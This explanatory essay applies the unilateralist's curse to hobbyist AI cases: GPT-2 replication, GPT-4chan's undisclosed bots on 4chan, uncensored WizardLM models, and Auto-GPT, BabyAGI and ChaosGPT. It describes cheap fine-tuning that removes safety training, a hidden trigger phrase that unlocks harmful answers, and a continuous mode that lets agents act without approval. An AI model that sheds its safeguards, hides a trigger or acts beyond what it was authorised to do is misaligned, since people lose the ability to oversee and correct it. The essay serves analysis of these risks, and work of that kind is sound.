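# Hobbyists who removed AI safety training or launched autonomous agents: early cases of the unilateralist's curse

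## The unilateralist's curse and the technical background

An uncensored model is a publicly downloadable AI model that someone, often a hobbyist working alone, has altered so that it rarely refuses requests. In 2023, a user of the open-source Auto-GPT software launched ChaosGPT, a program with the goal of destroying humanity. When Vice published *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’*, the program's only effect on the world had been two tweets from an account with 19 followers. Uncensoring a model and launching ChaosGPT are both examples of lone action, in which one person or a very small team does something that affects others without the consent of those affected, or of others who could have done the same but did not.

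Some people who act this way are reckless, but the unilateralist's curse is an argument about those who mean well and have thought about the risks. When several such people can each take a step alone, someone takes it more often than is good, because the person who most overrates the step decides whether it happens.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) is the standard statement of the argument. One of its examples is Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who imported a dozen or two European rabbits into Australia in 1859 for hunting. Many other people could have done so but had not. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland. A less clear-cut example is the *Progressive*, an American magazine whose staff worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and printed it in 1979. Probably only four governments knew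 the mechanism, and each had chosen to keep it secret. The staff believed that nuclear secrecy did more damage than publication would, and the paper leaves open whether they were wrong.

### The model and its arithmetic

Suppose that N people can each take a certain step, and that each wants to take it only if it does more good than harm. The step has a true value, V, which nobody knows. Each person's estimate equals V plus a random error, and each person acts if the estimate comes out above zero. When V is negative, a person goes wrong if the error is large enough to lift the estimate over zero. The probability of that is

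p = 1 − F(−V)

where F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x. Each person holds back with probability 1 − p. If the errors are independent, all N hold back with probability (1 − p)^N, and so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation 1, and the true value is −1, so the harm is about as large as a typical error of judgment. A single judge wrongly favours the step 16% of the time. With four equally good judges, the chance that at least one does so is 49.9%. With five it is 58%, and with twenty it is 97%.

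| True value of the step | 1 judge | 5 judges | 20 judges | 1,000 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 58% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| −2 | 2.3% | 11% | 37% | over 99.9% |
| −3 | 0.13% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 74% |

The right-hand column applies to anything that thousands of people can do at home. Only about one person in 740 would mistake a step worth −3 for a good one, but among a thousand people with equally good judgment, there is about a 74% chance that at least one takes it.

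This happens because the group's decision follows its highest estimate, which tends to be too high. The average of a large group's estimates tends to be close to the truth, but the highest estimate overshoots by an average of 1.16 standard deviations in a group of five, 1.87 in a group of twenty and 3.24 in a group of a thousand. Auction theorists call this pattern the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates an item's value wins it and so tends to overpay.

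In an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) proved that the risk of someone taking a harmful step climbs towards certainty as the group grows, unless the step is so bad that no possible error could make it look good. Their notes add that if the step is worth +1, the group misses out only when every member wrongly rejects it, which for five judges happens about once in 10,000 times. A group of people acting separately therefore hardly ever passes up a good opportunity, but it takes many bad ones.

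### What the argument assumes

The people in the model all want the common good and disagree only about whether the step serves it. Selfish and malicious people also do harm by acting alone, but explaining that takes no special theory. According to the 2013 notes, a self-interested person can go wrong either by wanting something that is bad for everyone else or by overestimating even their own benefit.

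Their errors must also be at least partly independent. If all twenty judges rely on the same mistaken article, the risk drops from 97% to 16%, the same as for a single judge. Real groups fall in between, and their members seldom know how many others are in the same position. Separately, shared optimism makes a bad step likely even with one actor. Shared pessimism can offset the curse for a time, but the risk still grows with the number of people.

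The unilateralist's curse arises only when one actor can take a step alone, as when anyone can post a file online and nobody can veto it. Where one refusal can block a step, as with a veto in the United Nations Security Council, good proposals fail too often because the most pessimistic estimate decides the outcome.

Finally, the step should affect other people in ways that are hard to undo. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as a matter of degree, with the problem at its worst when nobody can reverse the step. Even when a step can be reversed, doing so takes effort, the damage may come before anyone notices it, and people who disagree may repeatedly do and undo the same thing.

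All of this assumes that people act on their own estimates without considering what the restraint of others implies. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that informal discussions of the curse often leave this assumption out. People do seem to behave this way. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, in which elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to decision scenarios and laypeople played economic games. Participants often imposed an outcome on everyone when their own information made it look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. A dislike of being solely to blame for a bad result made them less willing to act. This effect was usually the weaker of the two, but it did reduce excess unilateral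 action when only a few people could act and they knew that the stakes were high.

### Three ways of lifting the curse

Bostrom and his co-authors propose a principle of conformity to counter the curse. Under this principle, people in this position should give weight to what the others would decide instead of acting on their own judgment alone. They should give it enough weight to remove the excess of bad actions. There are several ways to do this, and the right one depends on whether the people involved can find and talk to each other.

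The obvious remedy is shared deliberation. If five judges pool their estimates and act on the average, a step worth −1 goes ahead about 1.3% of the time, compared with 58% when any one of them can act alone. But the five may not know of one another, and they may still disagree after sharing all their facts. Sometimes discussing the step is itself dangerous, as when scientists must decide whether to reveal how a virus could spread through the air.

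Somebody who cannot talk to the others can still reason about their decisions. Sensible bidders at an auction offer less than they think an item is worth, because they know that winning would suggest they had overestimated it. Similarly, a person's decision to act changes the outcome only if everybody else has held back, and they probably had reasons for doing so.

A small example shows how strong this consideration can be. Suppose five researchers must each decide whether to publish a discovery. Publication is as likely to be good as bad, and each researcher has a private piece of evidence that points the right way 75% of the time. A researcher with favourable evidence would, on that evidence alone, put the chance that publication is good at 75%. But if the other four have stayed silent because their evidence was unfavourable, the chance falls to 1 in 28, or under 4%.

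But if everyone reasons like this, nobody publishes whatever their evidence, so silence carries no information and each researcher is back at 75%. The LessWrong essay, which adapts a result from the theory of jury voting, finds a stable solution in which people with favourable evidence publish only some of the time. In a group of fifteen with evidence of this quality, each person whose evidence is favourable should publish with a probability of about 15%. As the group grows, the chance that somebody publishes when publication is harmful then levels off at about 42% instead of climbing to 100%. That is an improvement, but the risk is still high, and a majority vote does far better.

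The bell-curve model leads to a simpler rule, which is to act only when the estimated value of a step exceeds zero by some margin. Bostrom and his co-authors calculate that, if good and bad steps are equally common, two people should each act only when their estimate exceeds 0.54, and four people only when it exceeds 1. For four people, this cuts the chance of taking a step worth −1 from 49.9% to about 9%, while a step worth +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time. To use the rule, a person must have some idea of how many others could act and must put a number on the value of the step. Bostrom and his co-authors doubt that people can usually do this.

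The paper's remaining approach, moral deference, requires less calculation. People can still believe the step is good, but they leave the decision to a rule or to the group. The paper's slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule helps. If only the tallest of five people may decide, the risk that someone takes a step worth −1 falls from 58% to 16%, the same as for a single judge. A majority vote lowers it to about 3%.

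In practice the rule may be a law or a professional custom. After two studies that some thought could help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for dangerous content and seek outside advice on them. In 1974 American microbiologists had already gone further by suspending research on recombinant DNA, the splicing of genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines. When no vote is possible, a person can imagine one and act only if a majority of those able to take the step would probably approve.

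It is hard to decide who should count toward that majority. People who thought the step a bad idea may never have learned how to take it, so a vote among those able to take it favours its supporters. Bostrom and his co-authors consider giving a vote to everyone the step would affect, but do not settle the question. They also concede that history may not support their principle, since much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on that concession to defend acting alone.

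### Open weights, safety training and agents

How many people can take a step, and whether anyone can undo it, are in the case of AI largely technical matters.

A language model is a neural network, a web of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. The numbers that record those strengths are the model's weights, or parameters, and whoever has the weights can run the model. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen or DeepSeek's R1. With a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, the company keeps the weights and customers use the model over the internet.

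The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes in detail the stages in which developers train a model. In the first stage, which is long and expensive, the model acquires general knowledge by processing an enormous quantity of text and other material. Developers then shape its behaviour with example answers and people's ratings of its output. Safety training is the part of this later work that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. The tendency to refuse is stored in the model's weights, along with everything else it has learned. Companies that run their own models often add filters that check inputs and outputs, but these are separate programs, and a person who has downloaded the weights need not use them.

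Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. People mostly fine-tune models for ordinary purposes, such as drafting legal documents, taking medical notes or working in languages that the original developer neglected. The same process can also undo safety training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites Lermen and colleagues, who reversed the safety training of a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters for under $200 worth of computing, and Qi and colleagues, who found that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety training. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few organisations can make one, but a great many people can afford to alter one. N in the formula above is the number of those people.

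Not everyone who could release a model's weights thinks that doing so would be harmful. Open weights let researchers test a model independently, let people keep private data on their own machines, and give poorer institutions access to technology they could not build. Well-informed people can weigh these benefits against the dangers and reach different conclusions, and the unilateralist's curse requires such differing estimates.

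Releasing a model's weights is hard to undo because people can copy them. The developer of a closed model can tighten its filters, cut off a customer, watch for misuse or shut the system down. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that none of these options remains once people have downloaded the weights, because they can copy, change and share the model out of the developer's sight. A developer who finds a flaw can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone switch to it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern because the risks cross borders and nobody can reverse them.

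Hosting sites such as Hugging Face, where most of these models are available, can delete a model. Bengio and colleagues consider that a significant obstacle for casual users, but deletion does not remove copies that others have already made. Uncensored models often spread through redistributors, who repackage other people's altered models to run on ordinary computers. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the AI security company 10a Labs found 3,471 original uncensored models that had appeared on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, and 8,164 repackaged versions, or about 2.4 for each original. The copies are in different accounts and formats, and some are on other sites, so a person who regrets publishing such a model changes very little by deleting the original.

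The actions of autonomous agents can also be hard to reverse. An agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out a series of actions, with little or no human approval of each step. The person who sets it up, its operator, gives it a goal in ordinary language and access to tools such as a web browser, a memory or an email account. The model repeatedly proposes an action, and the surrounding software carries it out and feeds the result back to the model. The operator can normally stop the agent at any time, whereas someone who has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies. But stopping an agent does not unsend its messages or return the money it has spent. Operators can prevent much of this by running the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment from which it cannot act directly on the outside world, but not if they want it to trade, post in public or write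 to strangers.

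## 2019 to 2023: a withheld GPT-2 copy, GPT-4chan and the first uncensored fine-tunes

### Connor Leahy's copy of GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short text with several coherent sentences. AI researchers at the time usually published the models they trained. OpenAI released a version with 124 million parameters but withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) attributed the decision to "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". The company feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce abuse and spam.

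OpenAI then released the larger versions in stages, one with 355 million parameters in May and one with 774 million in August. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the delays let the company see how people used a smaller model before it published a bigger one. But OpenAI had already described how GPT-2 worked and published part of the code, so anyone with enough skill and computing power could train a copy and put it online, and OpenAI could not stop them.

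Connor Leahy, then an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, was one of the people who tried to reproduce the largest GPT-2. In June 2019 he announced in a blog post that he had succeeded and would publish his copy unless somebody changed his mind. Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The artefacts of intelligence* (2023), draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers and gives a detailed account of what Leahy did and why.

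Leahy described himself to Shevlane as a "curious hacker" who distrusted authority. He had admired OpenAI, but saw its decision to withhold GPT-2 as corporate greed. The secrecy also attracted him to the project. He thought the model's frightening reputation would put off established researchers, but for him it made a copy "much cooler". He spent about 200 hours on the work during a semester break, with no previous experience of the software or this type of model.

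Leahy used about $43,000 worth of computing power, by his own estimate, which Google provided free through a programme that lent its specialised chips to researchers. Google had a commercial interest in seeing large models trained on them. Leahy had almost given up because his allocation was too small when the programme's staff offered him a much bigger machine. He believed that most people who had studied AI as undergraduates could have done the same with that hardware. If so, thousands of people had the skill to take this step, and the cost of computing was the main thing that stopped more of them from doing it.

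The blog post drew replies from AI researchers, cryptocurrency enthusiasts and a Spanish website about pregnancy and motherhood. Most people who wrote to Leahy wanted him to publish. He had also emailed OpenAI, and by the next day he was talking to Jack Clark, its head of policy, and some of the researchers who had built GPT-2. Clark explained the possible misuses in more detail than OpenAI had in public, citing Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea as an example. Afterwards, Leahy was more worried about the risks but still inclined to publish.

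A call with Buck Shlegeris changed Leahy's mind. Shlegeris worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe and which Leahy admired. Shlegeris thought a program that generated babble was a small danger compared with the far more powerful systems that might come later. But he argued that the developers of those systems would need time to check them, and would be more likely to take that time if the field respected a colleague's decision to hold something back. OpenAI had just tried to establish that custom, and Leahy's planned release would have broken it.

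Leahy agreed completely and kept his model private. He told Shevlane that he had not wanted to be the "famous case" of the first person to defy the new norm. In his view, the old norm was to publish everything or face ridicule, and he had helped sustain it by mocking OpenAI's caution.

In a 2021 podcast interview (The Jim Rutt Show, *Transcript of Currents 033*), Leahy said he still thought GPT-2 had probably not been dangerous. But he had come to believe that some later model would be, and he regretted shaming people who had reasonable concerns. So he withheld his copy for the sake of a norm, not because he expected it to do direct harm, which makes him an imperfect example of the principle of conformity.

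The copy Leahy withheld was also less capable than he had thought. Tests showed that it was much weaker than OpenAI's model. Rowan Zellers, who had led a team that built a similar system called Grover, thought Leahy had got nearly everything right but had used too little training data.

### How the withheld model came out

Others besides Leahy also held back. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, and nobody had yet released a full-size model. Hugging Face, which later became the main hosting site for open-weight models, had decided not to publish a larger model until OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 Labs thought people exaggerated the danger of fake news, but it followed OpenAI's lead out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the problem. OpenAI concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible".

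Within days two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a full-size copy of GPT-2. It performed slightly worse than the original on most tests but better than the largest version OpenAI had released. The students had emailed some of GPT-2's creators for technical advice and received no answer. They did not talk to OpenAI's policy staff about their plan to publish.

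They argued that GPT-2 was too easy to copy for secrecy to work. A determined attacker could build the model while everybody else waited for OpenAI. They had used about $500,000 worth of free computing from Google, but Gokaslan told Shevlane they had wasted most of it on experiments. He thought a patient person could build the model in just over a month for less than $10,000. Google's staff, who did not want a repeat of the publicity around Leahy, had asked the pair to release their model quietly.

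The project's lasting benefit was OpenWebText, a substitute that Gokaslan and Cohen assembled and shared because OpenAI had not published GPT-2's training text. According to Brown University's *AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023), people were still downloading it nearly 500,000 times a month four years later.

After the students' release, other developers had less reason to wait. In September 2019 the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a model slightly larger than GPT-2 that gave users more control over what it wrote. Zellers and his colleagues released the largest version of Grover the same month, arguing that comparable models were already public. Zellers had never liked the delay, because he believed the greatest danger lay in keeping such models from researchers who could develop defences against them.

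Three Salesforce researchers, Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2019), took a similar position in *Pretrained AI Models*. They mention a student who withheld his copy of GPT-2 in the hope of setting a norm, and argue that this kind of voluntary restraint is inadequate. In their view, AI researchers competing to top public rankings cannot be expected to judge the risks of that competition objectively. They add that OpenAI had only limited the distribution of its results while telling everyone what GPT-2 could do, and that knowing something is possible often spurs imitators more than detailed instructions would. Salesforce was publishing a rival model at the time, so the researchers had a stake in the issue, but the events of that summer support their view that it was hard to get everyone to show restraint.

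OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November 2019 and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Solaiman and her colleagues had watched forums where people organised disinformation and harassment. They found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, mostly among people with little technical understanding, and this discussion had declined by mid-May. The monitoring would probably have missed a government or a skilled criminal group. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that misuse was possible by fine-tuning GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

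Withholding the last and largest version seems to have achieved little. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people rated the credibility of its text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version that OpenAI had released in August. Training a comparable model from scratch also became cheap, costing around $20 according to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024).

Opinions of the staged release differed from the start. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, whose members included OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review that it was "a useful experiment", while Cohen remained critical. Shevlane calls it a partial success. He estimates that it delayed by four to seven months the point at which a malicious person could simply download a model like the full GPT-2. The delay ended because a few would not wait, although several organisations did.

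Leahy later published models himself. In 2020 he and friends founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out to build an open equivalent of GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger successor to GPT-2. He said on the podcast that researchers could not properly study the risks of such models while OpenAI withheld them. He also thought OpenAI had already done the most dangerous thing by showing that making models bigger made them much more capable. According to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, he ran the safety company Conjecture until 2026 and is US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI.

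In 2022 a YouTuber used GPT-J, one of EleutherAI's open-weight models, to make GPT-4chan. Leahy had discussed GPT-J in The Jim Rutt Show's *Currents 038* (2021).

### GPT-4chan

Yannic Kilcher is an AI researcher who explains scientific papers on YouTube. According to Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022), he trained GPT-4chan on 3.3 million threads from /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan. Many /pol/ users post racist, antisemitic and misogynist messages. The fine-tuned model wrote in the same way, and Kilcher called it "the most horrible model on the internet".

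Kilcher then let bots post the model's output on /pol/ without revealing that they were bots. The Next Web reported that the bots wrote over 15,000 messages in a day, more than a tenth of all posts on the board. Kilcher improved the system and ran it for another day, which brought the total to over 30,000 posts in 7,000 threads. Users were puzzled by a poster, apparently from the Seychelles, who seemed to be in every conversation at once, and many worked out that it was a bot.

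On 3 June 2022 Kilcher released a video about the experiment and published the model on Hugging Face, but kept the bots' code private. Fortune (2022) quotes his warning that "the model is quite vile", and his documentation advised people not to use it in the real world without understanding its behaviour and setting strict limits.

Part of the argument that followed took place on the model's Hugging Face page. In *Decision to Post*, the thread that opened the discussion, KCramer did not object to training a model on 4chan or testing it, but asked why Kilcher had let it publish 30,000 unfiltered messages. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, added that no ethics board would have approved the experiment, which had exposed people, many of them probably teenagers, to generated abuse without their knowledge or consent. She also objected to letting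 anyone download the model. Medical researchers who share sensitive data often make applicants register, describe their project and sign an agreement, and she wanted the same for models that could do harm.

Kilcher asked her for "an actual, concrete instance of harm" that people could not also have caused with GPT-2, GPT-J or a list of swear words. He considered the bots a separate matter, because Hugging Face only stored the model. He told the technology site The Verge that the project was a prank and that the bots had done little harm on a board where people already expected bots and foul language.

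Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the 4chan experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" and said that the company would probably have tried to talk Kilcher out of it. But after a long internal debate, Hugging Face decided to keep the model. Kilcher had warned users clearly, and the company had disabled the feature that let visitors try the model on its page. Delangue thought that researchers could use the model to learn about its risks, the weaknesses of existing tests and the parts of the web included in other models' training data.

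Several people in the thread replied that the main danger came from letting people download the model, since anyone who had it could generate abuse in bulk. Hugging Face quickly introduced a system for restricting access, applied it to GPT-4chan and soon afterwards disabled the model. By then people had downloaded it more than 1,400 times, according to an essay by Andrey Kurenkov in The Gradient, an online magazine about AI. Several had also put copies elsewhere, and one of them wrote in the Hugging Face thread that he did so because he thought the model should remain available.

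Kilcher consulted Hugging Face about storing the model, but apparently consulted nobody outside his own circle about the bots. A Hugging Face employee said that he had contacted the company before the upload, when its system for restricting access was not ready, and that it should probably have asked him to wait. Kurenkov read the text messages about the project on Kilcher's public chat server and found no discussion of ethics or possible harm in about three months of work. The messages suggested that Kilcher had at first planned a paper on whether the bots could pass as people, and that he had expected AI ethics researchers to react badly.

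A few days after the release, Kurenkov argued that the absence of a documented injury did not settle anything. He compared this defence to publishing a kit for making malware and then pointing out that nobody had been hurt yet. Another critic wrote that air pollution causes cancer even though nobody can trace a particular tumour to a particular chimney. Kilcher conceded that more information always has some effect but doubted that this one was significant, pointing out that most websites make automated posting difficult and that even 4chan had blocked him.

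The dispute was about how much difference one more hateful text generator made when people could already build their own. *Automated Trolling*, by Vee, notes that anyone with a little technical knowledge could download GPT-4chan and produce more of the same language. Someone starting from GPT-J would first have had to find the data and train the model. Kilcher had done that work for them, but a moderately skilled programmer could have done it too. The known facts fit a small increase in risk better than they fit either side's strongest claims.

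Kilcher also argued that the model had scientific value because it scored slightly higher than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Kurenkov found this unconvincing. Models that have learned popular errors do badly on the multiple-choice part of the test, so GPT-3, GPT-J and GPT-4chan all did worse than random guessing, GPT-4chan by the smallest margin. Fine-tuning had probably made GPT-4chan lose some of the misconceptions and answer more randomly. Kurenkov granted that researchers could use the model to study hate speech detection, but Kilcher could have sent it to those who asked, as he was already doing with the records of the bots' conversations.

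On 21 June two Stanford professors, Percy Liang and Rob Reich, circulated a public condemnation of Kilcher's actions. According to AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber’s language model prank*, 360 people had signed it by 5 July, including researchers at DeepMind, Google and Microsoft. Liang and Reich accepted that there could be good reasons to train a model on toxic speech, such as detecting it. They mainly objected to the bots, which they said did "not meet any test of reasonableness", and wrote that Kilcher's actions "deserve censure".

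Dustin Tran, a researcher at Google Brain, opposed deploying the model without restrictions but also disliked the letter. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* quotes him saying that a condemnation of one independent researcher "smells of unnecessary pitchfork behaviour". Many of Kilcher's viewers took his side, and users of the forum Hacker News generally liked the project. After Oakden-Rayner criticised Kilcher, she received transphobic and other hateful messages, and Kilcher condemned them.

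In 2019 Leahy announced his plan and heard the objections before acting. Kilcher's critics learned of GPT-4chan only after the bots had finished posting and the model was online.

### The LLaMA leak and Eric Hartford's uncensored models

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters. It offered the weights to researchers who applied for them and agreed not to use them commercially. This restriction depended on every recipient respecting it. About a week later somebody posted a link to the files on 4chan, and copies spread across the internet, giving hobbyists a far better model to fine-tune than GPT-J.

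LLaMA was a base model, which means it had not yet been trained to follow instructions or to refuse harmful ones. Several groups taught it to answer questions by fine-tuning it on example conversations. Writing thousands of examples by hand would have been slow and expensive, so they usually had OpenAI's ChatGPT generate the answers. ChatGPT sometimes refused because of its safety training, so models trained on its answers, such as Alpaca, Vicuna and WizardLM, learned to refuse too, whether or not their makers wanted this.

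In spring 2023 Eric Hartford, a developer who later made the widely used Dolphin models, published versions of WizardLM that rarely refused. In his post *Uncensored Models*, Hartford explains that he removed as many refusals and answers he considered biased as he could from WizardLM's training examples, then trained the base model on the rest. He was making a new model trained without most of the refusals, rather than stripping safety training from a finished one. The training took about a day on rented computers, and he adapted a program that other people had already used on Vicuna. He wrote the post because many people had asked him how he did it.

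Hartford gives four reasons for making such models. The first is that people's values differ. He argues that ChatGPT's answers reflected American popular culture, American law and progressive politics, and that other countries, religions and parties deserved their own models. Alignment here means the values and limits that developers train into a model. Hartford denies that there is "one true correct alignment" and sees no reason why it should be OpenAI's even if there were.

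Hartford also argues that refusals get in the way of legitimate work. A novelist may need a character who commits rape or murder, and many models would not help write the scene. He defends erotic role-play as a legal use of a model and curiosity about dangerous subjects as harmless in itself, writing that wanting to know how a bomb works is very different from building one.

His third argument is about ownership. "It's my computer, it should do what I want", he writes, and he compares the model to a toaster, a car and a knife, which all do what their owners want. Finally, he wants people to be able to add whatever alignment they choose. He argues that they need to start with a model that follows instructions but has no built-in values, because otherwise they would be building on top of OpenAI's. The documentation for *WizardLM-30B-Uncensored*, published under QuixiAI, the name Hartford now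 uses for his work, gives this as the model's purpose.

Hartford thinks some models should be aligned. He calls OpenAI's alignment "actually pretty good" for general purposes and says it is clearly right for an easily accessible public chatbot to resist questions about making bombs or drugs. Alignment also protects the company that runs the service from legal and political trouble. But he defends letting people who run a model themselves choose whether it is censored, and he holds them responsible for how they use it. His documentation warns that the model "has no guardrails". It says that users can't blame the model any more than they could blame a knife or a gun, and that publishing its output is the same as publishing their own words.

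Some of these reasons justify more than others. The argument from ownership supports altering a model on one's own computer, which affects other people very little. But Hartford gave the altered model to everyone, including people whose values he did not know and whose conduct he could not supervise. His plan for users to add their own alignment later has a similar weakness, because nobody has to add any. The arguments from fiction and cultural variety do support publication, because most novelists and religious groups could not make such a model themselves. But these arguments have to be weighed against what the least responsible users might do. Hartford did not estimate this risk in his post, and he told readers who thought uncensored models should not exist at all that they were "probably on the wrong blog".

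Most of the comments under the post are friendly. One reader thanked Hartford for help with research, and another offered powerful hardware for training an uncensored coding model. A French reader did not yet know enough to apply the method but planned to come back in a few weeks. One critic dismissed the talk of justice as cover for a wish to write erotic role-play. Another made a more serious objection. Refusals are fairly easy to spot, but whoever deletes the "biased" answers must first decide which ones are biased, and the critic asked whether that would simply replace OpenAI's bias with Hartford's. The objection challenges the basis of his case for neutral models, and he did not answer it under the post.

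### Weakening safety training by accident

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, and this time it let almost anyone download the weights. Meta had given the chat versions extensive safety training. Hartford's method started from a base model, so it gave little evidence of how well such training would survive if somebody fine-tuned the chat model.

In October 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues tested this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, using the smallest Llama 2 chat model (7 billion parameters) and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune through its own service. They wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibited, and gave them to each model before and after fine-tuning. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the table shows the share that received a 5.

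| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama 2 chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

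The starting figures vary because the researchers gave the models different standing instructions with each set of data.

Qi and colleagues undid most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training by fine-tuning the model on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Developers had used thousands or even millions of examples for that training. The fine-tuned models also complied with kinds of harmful requests not covered by the examples. The researchers concluded that safety training made only fairly shallow changes to a model. They got similar results with ten examples that encouraged obedience but contained nothing harmful, so a company could not solve the problem just by screening its customers' data for dangerous material.

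The lower rows matter more for hobbyists who mean no harm. Alpaca and Dolly are collections of everyday questions and tasks, commonly used to make models more helpful. One pass through either collection still weakened both models' safety training. The effect was much smaller than with harmful examples, and after training on Alpaca the Llama model still avoided the worst grade on 84% of the requests. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may partly forget its earlier training as it learns something new, or that training it to be helpful may weaken its tendency to refuse.

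They imagine someone who fine-tunes a model to tutor high-school pupils and trusts the developer's safety training to survive. The unilateralist's curse does not describe this case, because this person makes no decision about refusals and may never learn that there was a decision to make.

Adding 100 examples of proper refusals to the 100 harmful examples in the fine-tuning data cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of worst-grade answers from 91.8% to 23.0%. Adding refusals to the Alpaca dataset cut the rate from 31.8% to about 20%, still well above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning. Tests after fine-tuning could also miss unsafe behavior. The researchers trained one version that gave the worst-grade answer to only 4.2% of the harmful requests, but to 63.3% once a secret phrase was added. OpenAI could still require refusal examples and safety tests for every model that customers fine-tuned through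 its service, but Meta could not do this for downloaded copies of Llama 2.

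## 2023: ChaosGPT and the first self-directed agents

In spring 2023, while Hartford was removing refusals from WizardLM's training examples, other hobbyists were connecting OpenAI's models to software that could act on what the models wrote. Two of these programs, Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, introduced many people to autonomous agents. ChaosGPT was a modified copy of Auto-GPT.

### How Auto-GPT and BabyAGI worked

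Toran Bruce Richards, who ran a small Edinburgh software company called Significant Gravitas, put Auto-GPT on the code-sharing site GitHub on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. He described it as a program that "autonomously develops and manages businesses to increase net worth".

Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, had a similar idea at almost the same time. According to Kahn (2023), *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, he noticed people using ChatGPT as a "co-founder" that wrote their business plans and marketing copy, and wondered whether GPT-4 could run the whole company. He built a prototype and tweeted about it. A friend named it BabyAGI, after artificial general intelligence, the hypothetical AI that could do most things a person can. Nakajima did not mean to suggest that he had built one. The published script had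 105 lines of working code.

BabyAGI called the same language model three times in each round, with different instructions. The user typed in an objective and a first task. One user of OpenAI's developer forum chose "Become a machine learning expert" and "Learn about tensors". The first call carried out the task, which here meant writing about tensors, and the program stored the answer in a database. The second call used the objective and that answer to propose further tasks. The third sorted the list by priority. The program then started again from the top, looking up relevant earlier answers as it went, and the script included no condition for stopping.

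Auto-GPT could carry out actions, while Nakajima's original only produced text. In each round, the model output its reasoning and a command for the software to carry out, such as searching the web or saving a file. Normally the user had to approve each command first. Continuous mode removed that check, and Richards warned that it was "potentially dangerous" and might make the program "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorise". Like Kilcher and Hartford, Richards published something he considered risky and relied on a written warning to make people careful.

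Other developers began copying and changing the code within days. Nakajima, who was new to GitHub, was surprised that anyone ran his code. By mid-April, according to Kahn, several groups had built versions of BabyAGI that could act on the internet, and people were using such agents to look for sales leads, prepare for podcasts and debug software. Auto-GPT eventually collected more than 157,000 stars, which GitHub users use to bookmark projects they like, and over 50,000 people joined its chat server, according to OpenUK's *Toran Bruce Richards*. BabyAGI had about 21,900 stars, according to Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software. Richards later turned his project into a company. He is its chief executive, and it sells a platform on which customers build agents, according to AutoGPT's *Toran Bruce Richards*.

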